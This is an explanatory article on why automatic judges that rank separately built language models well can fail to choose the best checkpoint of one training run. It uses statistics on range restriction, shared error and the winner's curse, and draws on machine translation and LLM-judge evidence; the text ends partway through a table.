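# Why a proxy that ranks different models well can fail to pick the best checkpoint of one training run

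## Two uses of an automatic score: ranking models and choosing a checkpoint

Developers of language models rely on automatic scores because human judgment is slow and expensive. Such a score is a proxy for the quality the developer cares about, which is called the target. Developers usually measure the target by asking people which of two answers they prefer or by counting correct answers to new questions. For open-ended work such as essays or advice, where no answer key exists, a common proxy is a judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other models. Developers came to trust judges because they ranked well-known models in much the same order as people do. Developers then started using judges to choose among nearly identical versions of a single model, but ranking different models well does not guarantee that a judge will choose well among these versions.

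Suppose a team wants a model to answer customers' emails. It fine-tunes an existing language model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. The training program saves ten copies along the way, and the team can release only one. The team has a judge whose ranking of public models closely matches the ranking by human voters, so it runs the judge on all ten copies with a few hundred test prompts and keeps the copy with the highest score. But the judge's agreement with voters was measured on models that different companies built at different sizes from different data, while the ten copies have the same origin and differ only in how long they trained.

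### Why one training run leaves several candidates

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, at one step of training. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways to choose one when a model learns from rewards for its outputs. A developer can save checkpoints regularly and pick the highest scorer afterwards, or keep only the best one so far. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) formally treats a completed run as a sequence of checkpoints, from which a selection rule keeps the one with the best value of some signal, given a limited number of validation examples (those held back from training).

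Several checkpoints of a run are often good enough to use, and the last is not always the best, since a model that trains too long on a small dataset can start to memorize it. The traditional guide is validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts held-out text, but the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the best one. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on 11 runs that trained question-answering agents by imitation. In ten of them, the loss was lowest after the first epoch, or full pass through the data, yet the checkpoint that answered the most held-out questions correctly always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing by loss would have lowered these agents' success rates by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9.

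Those developers had questions with known answers and could count successes. A team whose model writes emails would have to ask people to compare its outputs, which is slow. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students compare pairs of answers and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. At that pace, comparing ten checkpoints with one fixed model on 500 prompts would take 250 to 417 hours, and the team would have to start again after every change to its training recipe. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) call human evaluation of each new iteration infeasible. They add that more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, a family of methods for training models on preference data, report results only from AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluator.

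### How a judge produces a score for a whole model

A judge evaluates individual answers, so its verdicts must be combined into one number per model. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the ranking procedure into four parts: the set of prompts, the judge model, the type of verdict and the method of combining verdicts.

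The simplest verdict is a score for one answer at a time. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay reaches the length the user asked for. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, works through the checklist and then scores the answer from 1 to 10. A model's final score is the average over all requests after subtracting 5 from each score and doubling the result, so a model whose answers are borderline acceptable scores near zero.

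A judge can also compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Judges may favor an answer because of its position, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. With ten models and 500 prompts, comparing every pair in both orders takes 45,000 verdicts, while comparing each model only with one fixed reference model takes 10,000. Some evaluators have the judge rank a longer list of answers at once. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) covers this listwise format and the other two.

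Comparisons with a reference model are usually summarized by the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval, which uses 805 instructions. For each one, the judge sees the tested model's answer next to the reference model's and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, so the reference model compared with itself scores 50%. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 500 demanding prompts. Its judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference on a five-point scale, once with the answers in each order. Testing one model this way cost about $20.

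Averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the noise from individual prompts, but it does not reduce a bias that recurs on all of them. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 22.9% when prompted to be concise and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible. They corrected for length with a regression that separates its effect from the effects of the model and the instruction, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. After this correction, the win rates for the two prompts were 41.9% and 51.6%.

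### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Developers check a judge's reliability by comparing its judgments with people's, usually the votes on Chatbot Arena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), this public website began in 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, and later became LMArena. It is now a company named Arena. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it has gathered more than 10 million comparisons and sells detailed evaluations to AI labs.

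A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The platform chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Every language model gets a number, and the chance that voters choose model A over model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

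P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here a and b are the numbers for A and B, and fitting finds the values that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena publishes them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 100 points means voters who pick a winner choose the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Each score has a confidence interval. In the design Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

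The votes are a reasonable but noisy target. In the same check with graduate students, the crowd agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of pairs, and two experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Precise scores also require many votes. In the ranking of November 23, 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, a model with 4,262 votes had a margin of error of 10 points either way. A model with 84,188 votes, about twenty times as many, had a margin of 3 points. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another, which corresponds to a 50.3% to 49.7% split of decisive votes. Even Arena's crowd would have trouble ordering ten checkpoints that close together.

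### The standard validation

The usual test of a judge is the correlation between its results and Arena's across all models that both have scored. Three coefficients are common, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

| Model | Arena score | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 | 60% |
| B | 1200 | 42% |
| C | 1190 | 44% |
| D | 1000 | 15% |

Pearson's correlation is the covariance of the two columns of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, and here it is 0.996. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. The voters rank the models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, which gives 0.8. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The judge agrees with the voters on five of the six pairs, so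 tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. (When there are ties, a common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator.) The judge's one error is on B and C, the two closest models. It barely lowers Pearson's correlation, but anyone using this judge to choose between B and C would pick the wrong one.

The correlations that made LLM judges popular date from 2024. Dubois and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena, up from 0.94 without length control. They preferred Spearman because win rates are not linear in Elo scores. Lin and colleagues compared only the six top models and reported Pearson correlations with Arena of 0.95 for WildBench's scores of individual responses and the often-quoted 0.91 for Arena-Hard. These correlations depend on which models are compared, as *Auto-Arena* (2024) shows with a different set of nine.

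| Benchmark | Agreement with Arena | Models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Spearman 0.98 | 38 | Dubois and colleagues |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Spearman 0.82 | 9 | *Auto-Arena* |
| WildBench, single scores | Pearson 0.95 | 6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | Pearson 0.91 | 6 | Lin and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard | Spearman 0.93, tau 0.80 | 20 | Li and colleagues |
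| Arena-Hard | Spearman 0.86 | 9 | *Auto-Arena* |

Later results are more mixed. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested newer models against many different reference models, and the resulting rankings had an average tau of only 0.48 with Arena's ranking. They had an average tau of 0.90 with the ranking from comparing every model with every other, so using a single reference model explains little of the disagreement with people. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Before the Action* (2026), one judge's ranking of 16 models had a tau of 0.97 with the experts' ranking in financial analysis, but only 0.53 in biomedical science. Even in biomedical science, the judge and the experts agreed on the top three places, though they ranked one model further down nine places apart.

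Comparison with human rankings is still the accepted test. *JudgeArena* (2026) provides one interface to AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and other benchmarks, and checks judges against human preference data. It also combines existing human votes with a judge's verdicts to estimate the Arena score a new model would get.

### Cross-model and within-search validity

All the correlations above measure cross-model validity, which is how closely the proxy and target agree when ranking separately developed models. The team with ten checkpoints needs within-search validity, which is how closely the proxy and target agree when ranking the candidates from one search. A search is any procedure that produces a set of options, called the candidate set, and keeps one. How well does cross-model validity predict within-search validity?

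Proxies are typically validated on models that differ widely in quality, which gives some reason to doubt that they can choose between checkpoints. Lin and colleagues computed their wider correlations on 14 models, from Gemma 2B at 980 Arena points to a version of GPT-4 Turbo at 1251. With that gap, voters would choose the stronger model about 83% of the time, and a judge can easily agree with them. Li and colleagues name checkpoints of one training run as a case where a benchmark must separate similar models, and they warn that noise in the judgments can be mistaken for a real difference. Xu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both found that agreement with people drops sharply when models are close in quality. However, a proxy can also do better at choosing between checkpoints than at ranking different models. A judge that overrates long answers will rank a terse model too low on a leaderboard,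 but it may order ten checkpoints correctly if all ten write answers of the same length.

Teams also use automatic scores to choose among candidates other than checkpoints. A team may train the same base model a dozen times with different hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and keep one result. Gao and colleagues note that developers widely use automatic rankers to compare models fine-tuned from the same base. The candidates can also be answers to a single prompt. For example, the model writes four answers, and a judge or a reward model (a model trained on preference data to give a response a number) picks the one the user sees. The proxy may then score each answer only once, so its errors can't be averaged out over many prompts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* computes agreement among the answers to each query and then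 averages across queries, which suits this use.

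## The statistics: spread, shared error and the gain from selecting

How well a proxy orders a set of candidates depends on how much the candidates differ in quality and on how much the proxy's error differs from one candidate to the next. A simple model makes this precise. Write each candidate's score as

S = Q + E

where S is the proxy score, Q is the candidate's true quality (its value on the target, converted to the proxy's units) and E is the proxy's error. Assume for now that the error is independent of quality, so that knowing how good a candidate is gives no clue to whether the proxy overrates it.

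Because E is independent of Q, the covariance of S and Q is simply the variance of Q, and the variance of S is the sum of the variances of Q and E. With sd for standard deviation, Pearson's correlation between S and Q is therefore

correlation = var(Q) / (sd(S) × sd(Q)) = sd(Q) / √(var(Q) + var(E))

In this formula, the correlation depends only on the ratio of sd(E) to sd(Q). The same proxy can have a different correlation on another set of candidates because that ratio can change.

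### The same judge on ten models and ten checkpoints

Suppose a judge scores models on a 100-point scale and its errors have an sd of 3 points. Its developers test it on separately developed models whose quality has an sd of 10 points. The correlation between its scores and the models' quality is 10/√(100 + 9), or 0.96, which is close to the best published figures. A team then uses the judge on the checkpoints of one run, whose quality has an sd of 1 point. If the judge's errors still have an sd of 3 points across these checkpoints, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32.

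The judge is as accurate on checkpoints as it was on models. However, two models picked at random differ in quality by 11.3 points on average, while two checkpoints differ by 1.1 points. An error of 3 points is therefore small compared with the average difference between models, but large compared with the difference between checkpoints.

To get Kendall's tau from the correlation, assume also that Q and E follow normal distributions (bell curves). For any two candidates, the difference in quality and the difference in score then have the same correlation as Q and S. The chance that both differences have the same sign, which means that the proxy orders the pair correctly, is 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π. Subtracting the chance of the wrong order gives

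tau = (2/π) × arcsin(correlation)

The judge orders 91% of pairs correctly across models (tau = 0.81) but 60% within the run (tau = 0.20). Random guessing would order 50% correctly.

The gaps between candidates explain these averages. This judge puts two candidates in the right order 99% of the time when they differ by 10 points on the target, but 59% of the time when they differ by 1 point. A leaderboard with a wide range of models contains many pairs with large gaps, which keep the correlation high even if the judge does little better than chance on close pairs.

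### Range restriction

A correlation falls when the candidates cover a narrower range of quality, which statisticians call range restriction. For example, university entrance exam scores may predict grades well among all applicants but poorly among the students a selective university admits, because those students all had high scores.

If the errors stay the same, a developer can calculate the drop in advance. Let r be the correlation across models and let u be the sd of quality within the run divided by the sd of quality across models. The correlation within the run is then

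r′ = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

| Correlation across models | Half the spread | A fifth of the spread | A tenth of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Small differences between very high correlations matter. Judges with correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 look almost equally good on a leaderboard, but if the spread shrinks to a tenth, the second judge's correlation is nearly twice the first's.

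Correlations at two levels can even have opposite signs. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist William Robinson compared correlations between states and between people in the 1930 US census. States with a larger share of foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), but foreign-born people were slightly more likely to be illiterate (0.12). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. A correlation between groups is therefore weak evidence about the individuals within them, and the same caution applies to runs and their checkpoints.

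Pooling checkpoints from several runs makes this mistake easy to make. Suppose a team validates the judge on 100 checkpoints, ten from each of ten runs. The runs' average quality has an sd of 10 points, quality within each run has an sd of 1 point, and the judge's errors are independent with an sd of 3 points. The correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is √(101/110), or 0.96, over all 100 checkpoints, but only 0.32 within each run. Nearly all of the pooled correlation comes from differences between runs.

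### Errors that checkpoints share

These calculations assume that the judge's errors on ten checkpoints are as unrelated as its errors on ten companies' models, which is often too pessimistic. Checkpoints of one run start from the same weights and train on the same data, so they tend to have similar vocabulary, formatting, answer length and gaps in knowledge. If a judge overrates this style by 3 points, every checkpoint's score rises by about 3 points and the ranking stays the same. Using the same prompts for all the checkpoints helps in a similar way, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises every score.

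To include this in the model, split the error into two parts, E = B + D. The shared error B is the same for every candidate in the set, and the candidate-specific error D varies. The score gap between candidates 1 and 2 on the proxy is then

S₁ − S₂ = (Q₁ − Q₂) + (D₁ − D₂)

B cancels out, so the correlation within the run becomes sd(Q) / √(var(Q) + var(D)). A large total error therefore barely lowers the correlation as long as little of that error is candidate-specific.

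In the example, the judge's error variance is 3², or 9. If 95% of it is shared among the checkpoints, the candidate-specific part has a variance of 0.45 and an sd of 0.67 points. The correlation within the run rises from 0.32 to 0.83. The next table gives the result for other shares.

| Share of error variance that is shared | Correlation within the run | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
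|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.28 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 76% |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.62 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 91% |

When the checkpoints share 99% of the judge's error variance, the judge ranks them as well as it ranks the models, because the spreads of candidate-specific error and of quality are both ten times smaller among the checkpoints. Above 99%, it ranks the checkpoints better than it ranks the models. Sharing half the error variance hardly helps.

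A leaderboard correlation gives no information about this share, because the correlation depends only on how the judge's errors vary across separately developed models. Two judges with the same cross-model correlation of 0.96 could therefore have correlations of 0.32 and 0.97 within a run. Cross-model validity, whether high or low, does not determine within-search validity.

An error is also shared only while the trait that causes it is the same across candidates. When that trait changes in one candidate, the bias can change that candidate's score alone. In Dubois and colleagues' length experiment, changing the prompt nearly tripled one model's win rate. Similarly, if later checkpoints write longer answers than earlier ones, a judge that overrates length will favor them whether or not they are better.

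### Evidence from machine translation

Machine translation researchers saw both effects long before language models were used as judges. Their standard metric was BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with human reference translations, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined seven Arabic-to-English entries from an annual US government evaluation. Human raters ranked one entry first, but BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result.

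Across all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variance in raters' scores for how much of the meaning the translations preserved (R² = 0.14, the square of Pearson's correlation). Without the top entry, which was unusual, it explained 87%. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same pairs of translated texts. Removing the top entry narrowed the range of quality, which on its own should have lowered the correlation. The correlation rose because BLEU's error for that entry was large and specific to it, while its errors for the other six were mostly shared. The 87% is a rough estimate because it comes from only six systems.

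Callison-Burch and colleagues then deliberately looked for the same effect. They compared Systran, a commercial system built from hand-written rules, with two statistical systems for translating French into English. They had trained one of the two on only 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and the ratings showed that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran. The researchers concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing similar systems and for tracking broad, incremental changes to a single system, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) presents this as an established limit of the metric.

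Similar systems can still have different errors. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) cites earlier work in which BLEU agreed better with people on similar systems than on different types, but it also describes a failure among neural systems. Some developers use back-translation, which adds machine-translated text to the training data. Translations from systems trained with and without it can overlap equally with the reference translations, yet people find those from systems trained with it more fluent. A developer who used BLEU to decide whether to adopt back-translation could miss the improvement, even though both versions have the same design.

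von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, developed a way to measure errors that differ between systems. They used data from WMT 2023, an annual translation competition, where experts had marked errors and deducted points according to severity, so that a perfect translation scores 0. For each system, they estimated the average human rating that goes with each value of a metric. They then estimated the same curve for all systems pooled together. A metric that treats every system alike would produce the same curve each time. The difference between the rating that the pooled curve predicts for a system and the rating that experts actually gave it shows how far the metric overrates that system.

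XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human ratings in that year's competition, erred by different amounts for different systems. On Chinese-to-English translation, an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for one system and −10.2 for another. Over the 15 systems, the error ranged from 0.82 points too low to 2.00 points too high, a range of 2.8, compared with 4.5 for the human ratings. Some of this error does little harm to the ranking, because XCOMET mostly underrated the best systems and overrated the worst ones, which compresses the differences without reversing them. When von Däniken and colleagues split a single system's ratings into random halves and treated the halves as separate systems, they got much smaller ranges on this language pair, so the differences between systems are not just noise.

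Comparing two of the entries is close to choosing between checkpoints. Judging by their names, both used NLLB, a translation model from Meta, but generated text differently. "Greedy" takes the most likely next word at every step, while "MBR-BLEU" produces several translations and keeps the one that overlaps most with the others. On Chinese-to-English, XCOMET overrated the two entries by 2.00 and 1.63 points. Most of that error is shared and cancels when the entries are compared, but the remaining difference of 0.36 points is larger than the true gap of 0.21, so XCOMET put the two in the wrong order. The data also cover GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge prompted to find translation errors.

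| Language pair | Gap in human rating | Better entry | XCOMET's order | GEMBA-MQM's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew to English | 0.11 | MBR-BLEU | Wrong | Right |
| Chinese to English | 0.21 | MBR-BLEU | Wrong | Wrong |
| English to German | 1.25 | Greedy | Right | Right |

Both metrics got the order right where the gap was large, but together they made three errors in four attempts where it was small. With so few comparisons, this is only an illustration. The human averages also have sampling error, so expert ratings of more sentences might reverse the two smallest gaps.

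### Loss as a proxy within and across model families

A language model's loss is another proxy that can behave differently across models than within a family. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, by their loss on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The Spearman correlation between this ranking and accuracy on six difficult benchmarks averaged only 0.36. Statistics drawn from how well the models predict each step of a written solution did much better, with a correlation of 0.81 for the best combination.

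Loss is more reliable when the models have the same training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models pretrained on the same data have equal capabilities when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or hyperparameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build their method in *Small-Scale Experiments* on this finding. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a controlled comparison of ways to stretch a limited supply of data. Plotting benchmark results against validation loss put the runs from every method and model size on a single curve. The loss of these models therefore has little candidate-specific error.

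There is partial evidence that loss works well within a run, where the data is also the same. Patel and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, through pretraining and fitted a curve from loss to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Up to step 80,000, the curve explained more than 90% of the variance in accuracy. But a model improves greatly over the early part of pretraining, so a good fit across that wide range of quality is little evidence that loss can choose among ten similar checkpoints. At the end of training, at step 1.4 million, the curve missed the true accuracy by 9.4 percentage points. Over ten benchmarks, the typical error was 5.9 points for loss and 2.4 points for the researchers' own statistics. They do not report how well loss ranks the checkpoints of the run.

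How well loss ranks models also depends on the text used to measure it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two rankings of models from the AliceAI developers' experiments, one by loss and one by average benchmark score. The agreement score was only 42% when loss was measured on held-out documents from the training data, but between 87% and 94% with other texts selected for the purpose.

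An even clearer failure comes from models of the same size. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model further in 50 ways, varying the data and the training objective. They then fine-tuned all 50 variants and checked whether perplexity (a transformation of the loss, where lower is better) had predicted the better of two variants. Lower perplexity generally goes with better results across models of different sizes, but among these 50 variants, the one with lower perplexity did better in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task.

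Perplexity must have tended to overrate the worse variants, because range restriction alone cannot push the share of correct pairs below 50%. When error is independent of quality, a narrower range of quality only pulls that share down toward 50%. The training objectives are a likely cause. Ordinary perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, which some variants were trained to do, while others were trained to fill in missing passages. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on missing passages instead, it picked the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs.

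In this statistical model, such a reversal is also more likely in a narrow set. If error and quality are correlated, the covariance of score and quality is var(Q) + cov(E, Q), which is negative when the correlation between error and quality is below −sd(Q)/sd(E). For the judge in the example, this threshold is −1/3 within the run, so a moderate negative correlation would make the ranking of checkpoints worse than random. Across models the threshold is −10/3, which no correlation can reach, so the same kind of error can do only limited damage to a leaderboard.

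### The gain from choosing the highest score

A team with ten checkpoints needs one good checkpoint rather than a full ranking, so the useful quantity is how much better the checkpoint the judge scores highest is than one picked at random.

Under the normal assumptions, this takes two steps. The highest of k independent scores lies, on average, m × sd(S) above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and sd 1. For ten candidates, m is 1.54. The expected quality of a candidate, given its score, is then a fixed fraction of its lead over the mean score:

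expected lead in quality = correlation² × lead in score

Since sd(S) equals sd(Q) divided by the correlation, multiplying the two gives

expected gain = correlation × sd(Q) × m

In the run with independent errors, sd(S) is 3.16 points, so the winning checkpoint appears to be 4.9 points above the run's average. Its expected quality is only 0.32 × 1 × 1.54, or 0.5 points, above the average, which is a tenth of the apparent lead. In about three searches out of ten, the winner is worse than the run's average. If 95% of the error variance is shared, the apparent lead falls to 1.9 points, but the expected real lead rises to 1.3.

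Perfect selection, in which the team somehow knew every checkpoint's quality, would gain sd(Q) × m. Dividing the proxy's gain by this amount gives the recovery, the share of the possible gain that the proxy delivers:

recovery = (correlation × sd(Q) × m) / (sd(Q) × m) = correlation

Under these assumptions, recovery equals the correlation for any number of candidates. The judge recovers 96% of the possible gain across models. Within the run, it recovers 32% if its errors are independent and 83% if 95% of its error variance is shared. With the formula for tau, we can also convert pairwise accuracy into recovery. A judge that orders 60% of pairs correctly recovers about 31%, and one that orders 75% correctly recovers about 71%.

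The next table shows how the number of candidates affects the results in the run with independent errors. All figures are in points above the run's average.

| Candidates | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's real lead | Real lead with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Going from ten candidates to 100 adds 3 points to the apparent lead but only 0.3 to the real one. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic for checkpoints, because neighboring checkpoints resemble each other. Ten of them vary less than ten independent draws with the same standard deviation, so the best one stands out less.

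The gain also depends directly on sd(Q). Choosing the best of ten separately developed models with this judge gains 14.7 points on average, while even perfect selection within the run gains only 1.5. When checkpoints differ this little in quality, the best one is hard to find, but picking one at random loses at most 1.5 points on average.

### The winner's curse and regressional Goodhart

The difference between the apparent 4.9 points and the real 0.5 is an example of the winner's curse, in which the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the checkpoint that received it. A checkpoint can rank first because it is good, because its error raised its score, or both. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for favorable errors, even though the proxy is unbiased. The expected overstatement is (1 − correlation²) times the winner's lead, and it grows with the number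 of candidates.

Selecting a proxy for its agreement with benchmarks can also inflate that agreement. AliceAI's developers picked some of their code datasets because loss on them agreed with programming benchmarks, and the chosen set showed 94% agreement. Part of that figure probably comes from the selection, so agreement on new models would probably be lower.

Writers on AI safety know this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimize for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* and call the simplest regressional Goodhart. As in this section, they model the metric as the goal plus normally distributed noise. Accepting only candidates whose metric exceeds some threshold also selects for noise, so the goal's value is predictably lower than the metric's. They regard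 this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since Bayesian statistics provides a correction. In the example, the correction multiplies each checkpoint's lead over the average score by the squared correlation, which reduces a lead of 4.9 points to 0.5. This corrects the overestimate but does not improve the choice, because shrinking all ten leads by the same factor keeps them in the same order. The order can change only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, if the team tested one checkpoint on far fewer prompts, its lead should shrink more, and it might lose first place. The correction also requires the within-run correlation. A team that used the cross-model figure of 0.96 would shrink the lead only from 4.9 points to 4.5 and remain almost as overconfident.

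In this model the highest score is still the best choice, because expected quality always rises with the score. That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of strong optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors are long-tailed, meaning usually small but occasionally huge, raising the metric further can stop helping the goal or even harm it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

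Rare, large errors can spoil a search. Suppose, in the same example, that one checkpoint in twenty has a habit that adds 30 points to the judge's score without improving the answers. A set of ten contains at least one such checkpoint 40% of the time, and that checkpoint almost always gets the top score. The expected gain falls from 0.5 points to 0.3. If the habit also lowers true quality by 2 points, the top-scoring checkpoint is on average worse than one picked at random. Yet a validation on ten or twenty models could easily miss the problem, because it might not include any model with the habit.

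Experiments confirm that real proxies can have more damaging errors than independent normal noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a "gold" reward as a stand-in for true quality and optimizes models against an imperfect proxy for that reward. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly. In the experiments, the gold reward sometimes fell while the proxy reward was still rising. Either the noise had a different distribution or something else caused the fall, such as errors that the optimization itself created.

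## Judges compared with people when models are close in quality

If a judge's errors stay the same size, it should agree with people much less on models of similar quality than over a whole leaderboard. Researchers have tested this by comparing automatic and human rankings on close pairs alone, and agreement usually drops sharply. People also have trouble ranking close models, so it is harder to tell how much of the drop comes from the judge's errors.

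### Early evidence from translation and summarization

The organizers of WMT, the annual machine translation competition, rated each automatic metric by its Pearson correlation with human ratings over all the systems entered for a language pair. In 2019 the leading metrics reached correlations of around 0.9. But when the organizers kept only the four best systems, the correlations for seven of the 18 language pairs fell to around zero or below.

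Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that outliers, systems far better or worse than the rest, had inflated many of the metrics' high correlations with human ratings. When the two outliers among the 22 English-to-German systems were removed, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that compares translations with the original text instead of a human reference, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given a very bad system a low score, but its scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality. An outlier can also lower a correlation. On Gujarati-to-English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97.

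The low correlations among the four best systems are weaker evidence than they seem. Mathur and colleagues computed the correlation for each group of four neighboring systems in the German-to-English ranking. BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgments for the systems in second to fifth place, but its correlation was −1 for those in first to fourth. Replacing one of the four systems can't change a metric's validity that much, so a correlation over four close systems is mostly chance.

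Developers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi et al., 2021) measured pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that a metric orders the same way as human raters. The paper used 2.3 million ratings that Microsoft had collected for 4,380 translation systems. Over 3,344 pairs, BLEU's accuracy was 74.6%. The best metric, a neural network called COMET that was trained on human ratings, reached 83.4%.

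*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports correlations calculated only on pairs of summarization systems with small differences in automatic score, like those that developers commonly see. On such pairs, the best estimate of the correlation between human judgments and ROUGE, the field's standard word-overlap metric, was near zero. Two later studies applied the same idea to LLM judges.

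### Eight evaluators at small score gaps

Xu and colleagues tested eight automatic evaluators, most of which use LLM judges, against Chatbot Arena's ranking. For each evaluator, they computed Kendall's tau over all pairs of models, then over only the pairs whose scores on that evaluator differed by less than a threshold. Their more detailed experiments used the Arena ranking of May 15, 2024, which shared 46 models with AlpacaEval and 21 with WildBench.

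| Evaluator | All pairs | Gap under 0.5 | Under 1 | Under 2 | Under 5 | Under 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.58 | −0.62 | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| WildBench | 0.82 | – | – | – | – | 0.44 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
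| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | −0.60 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

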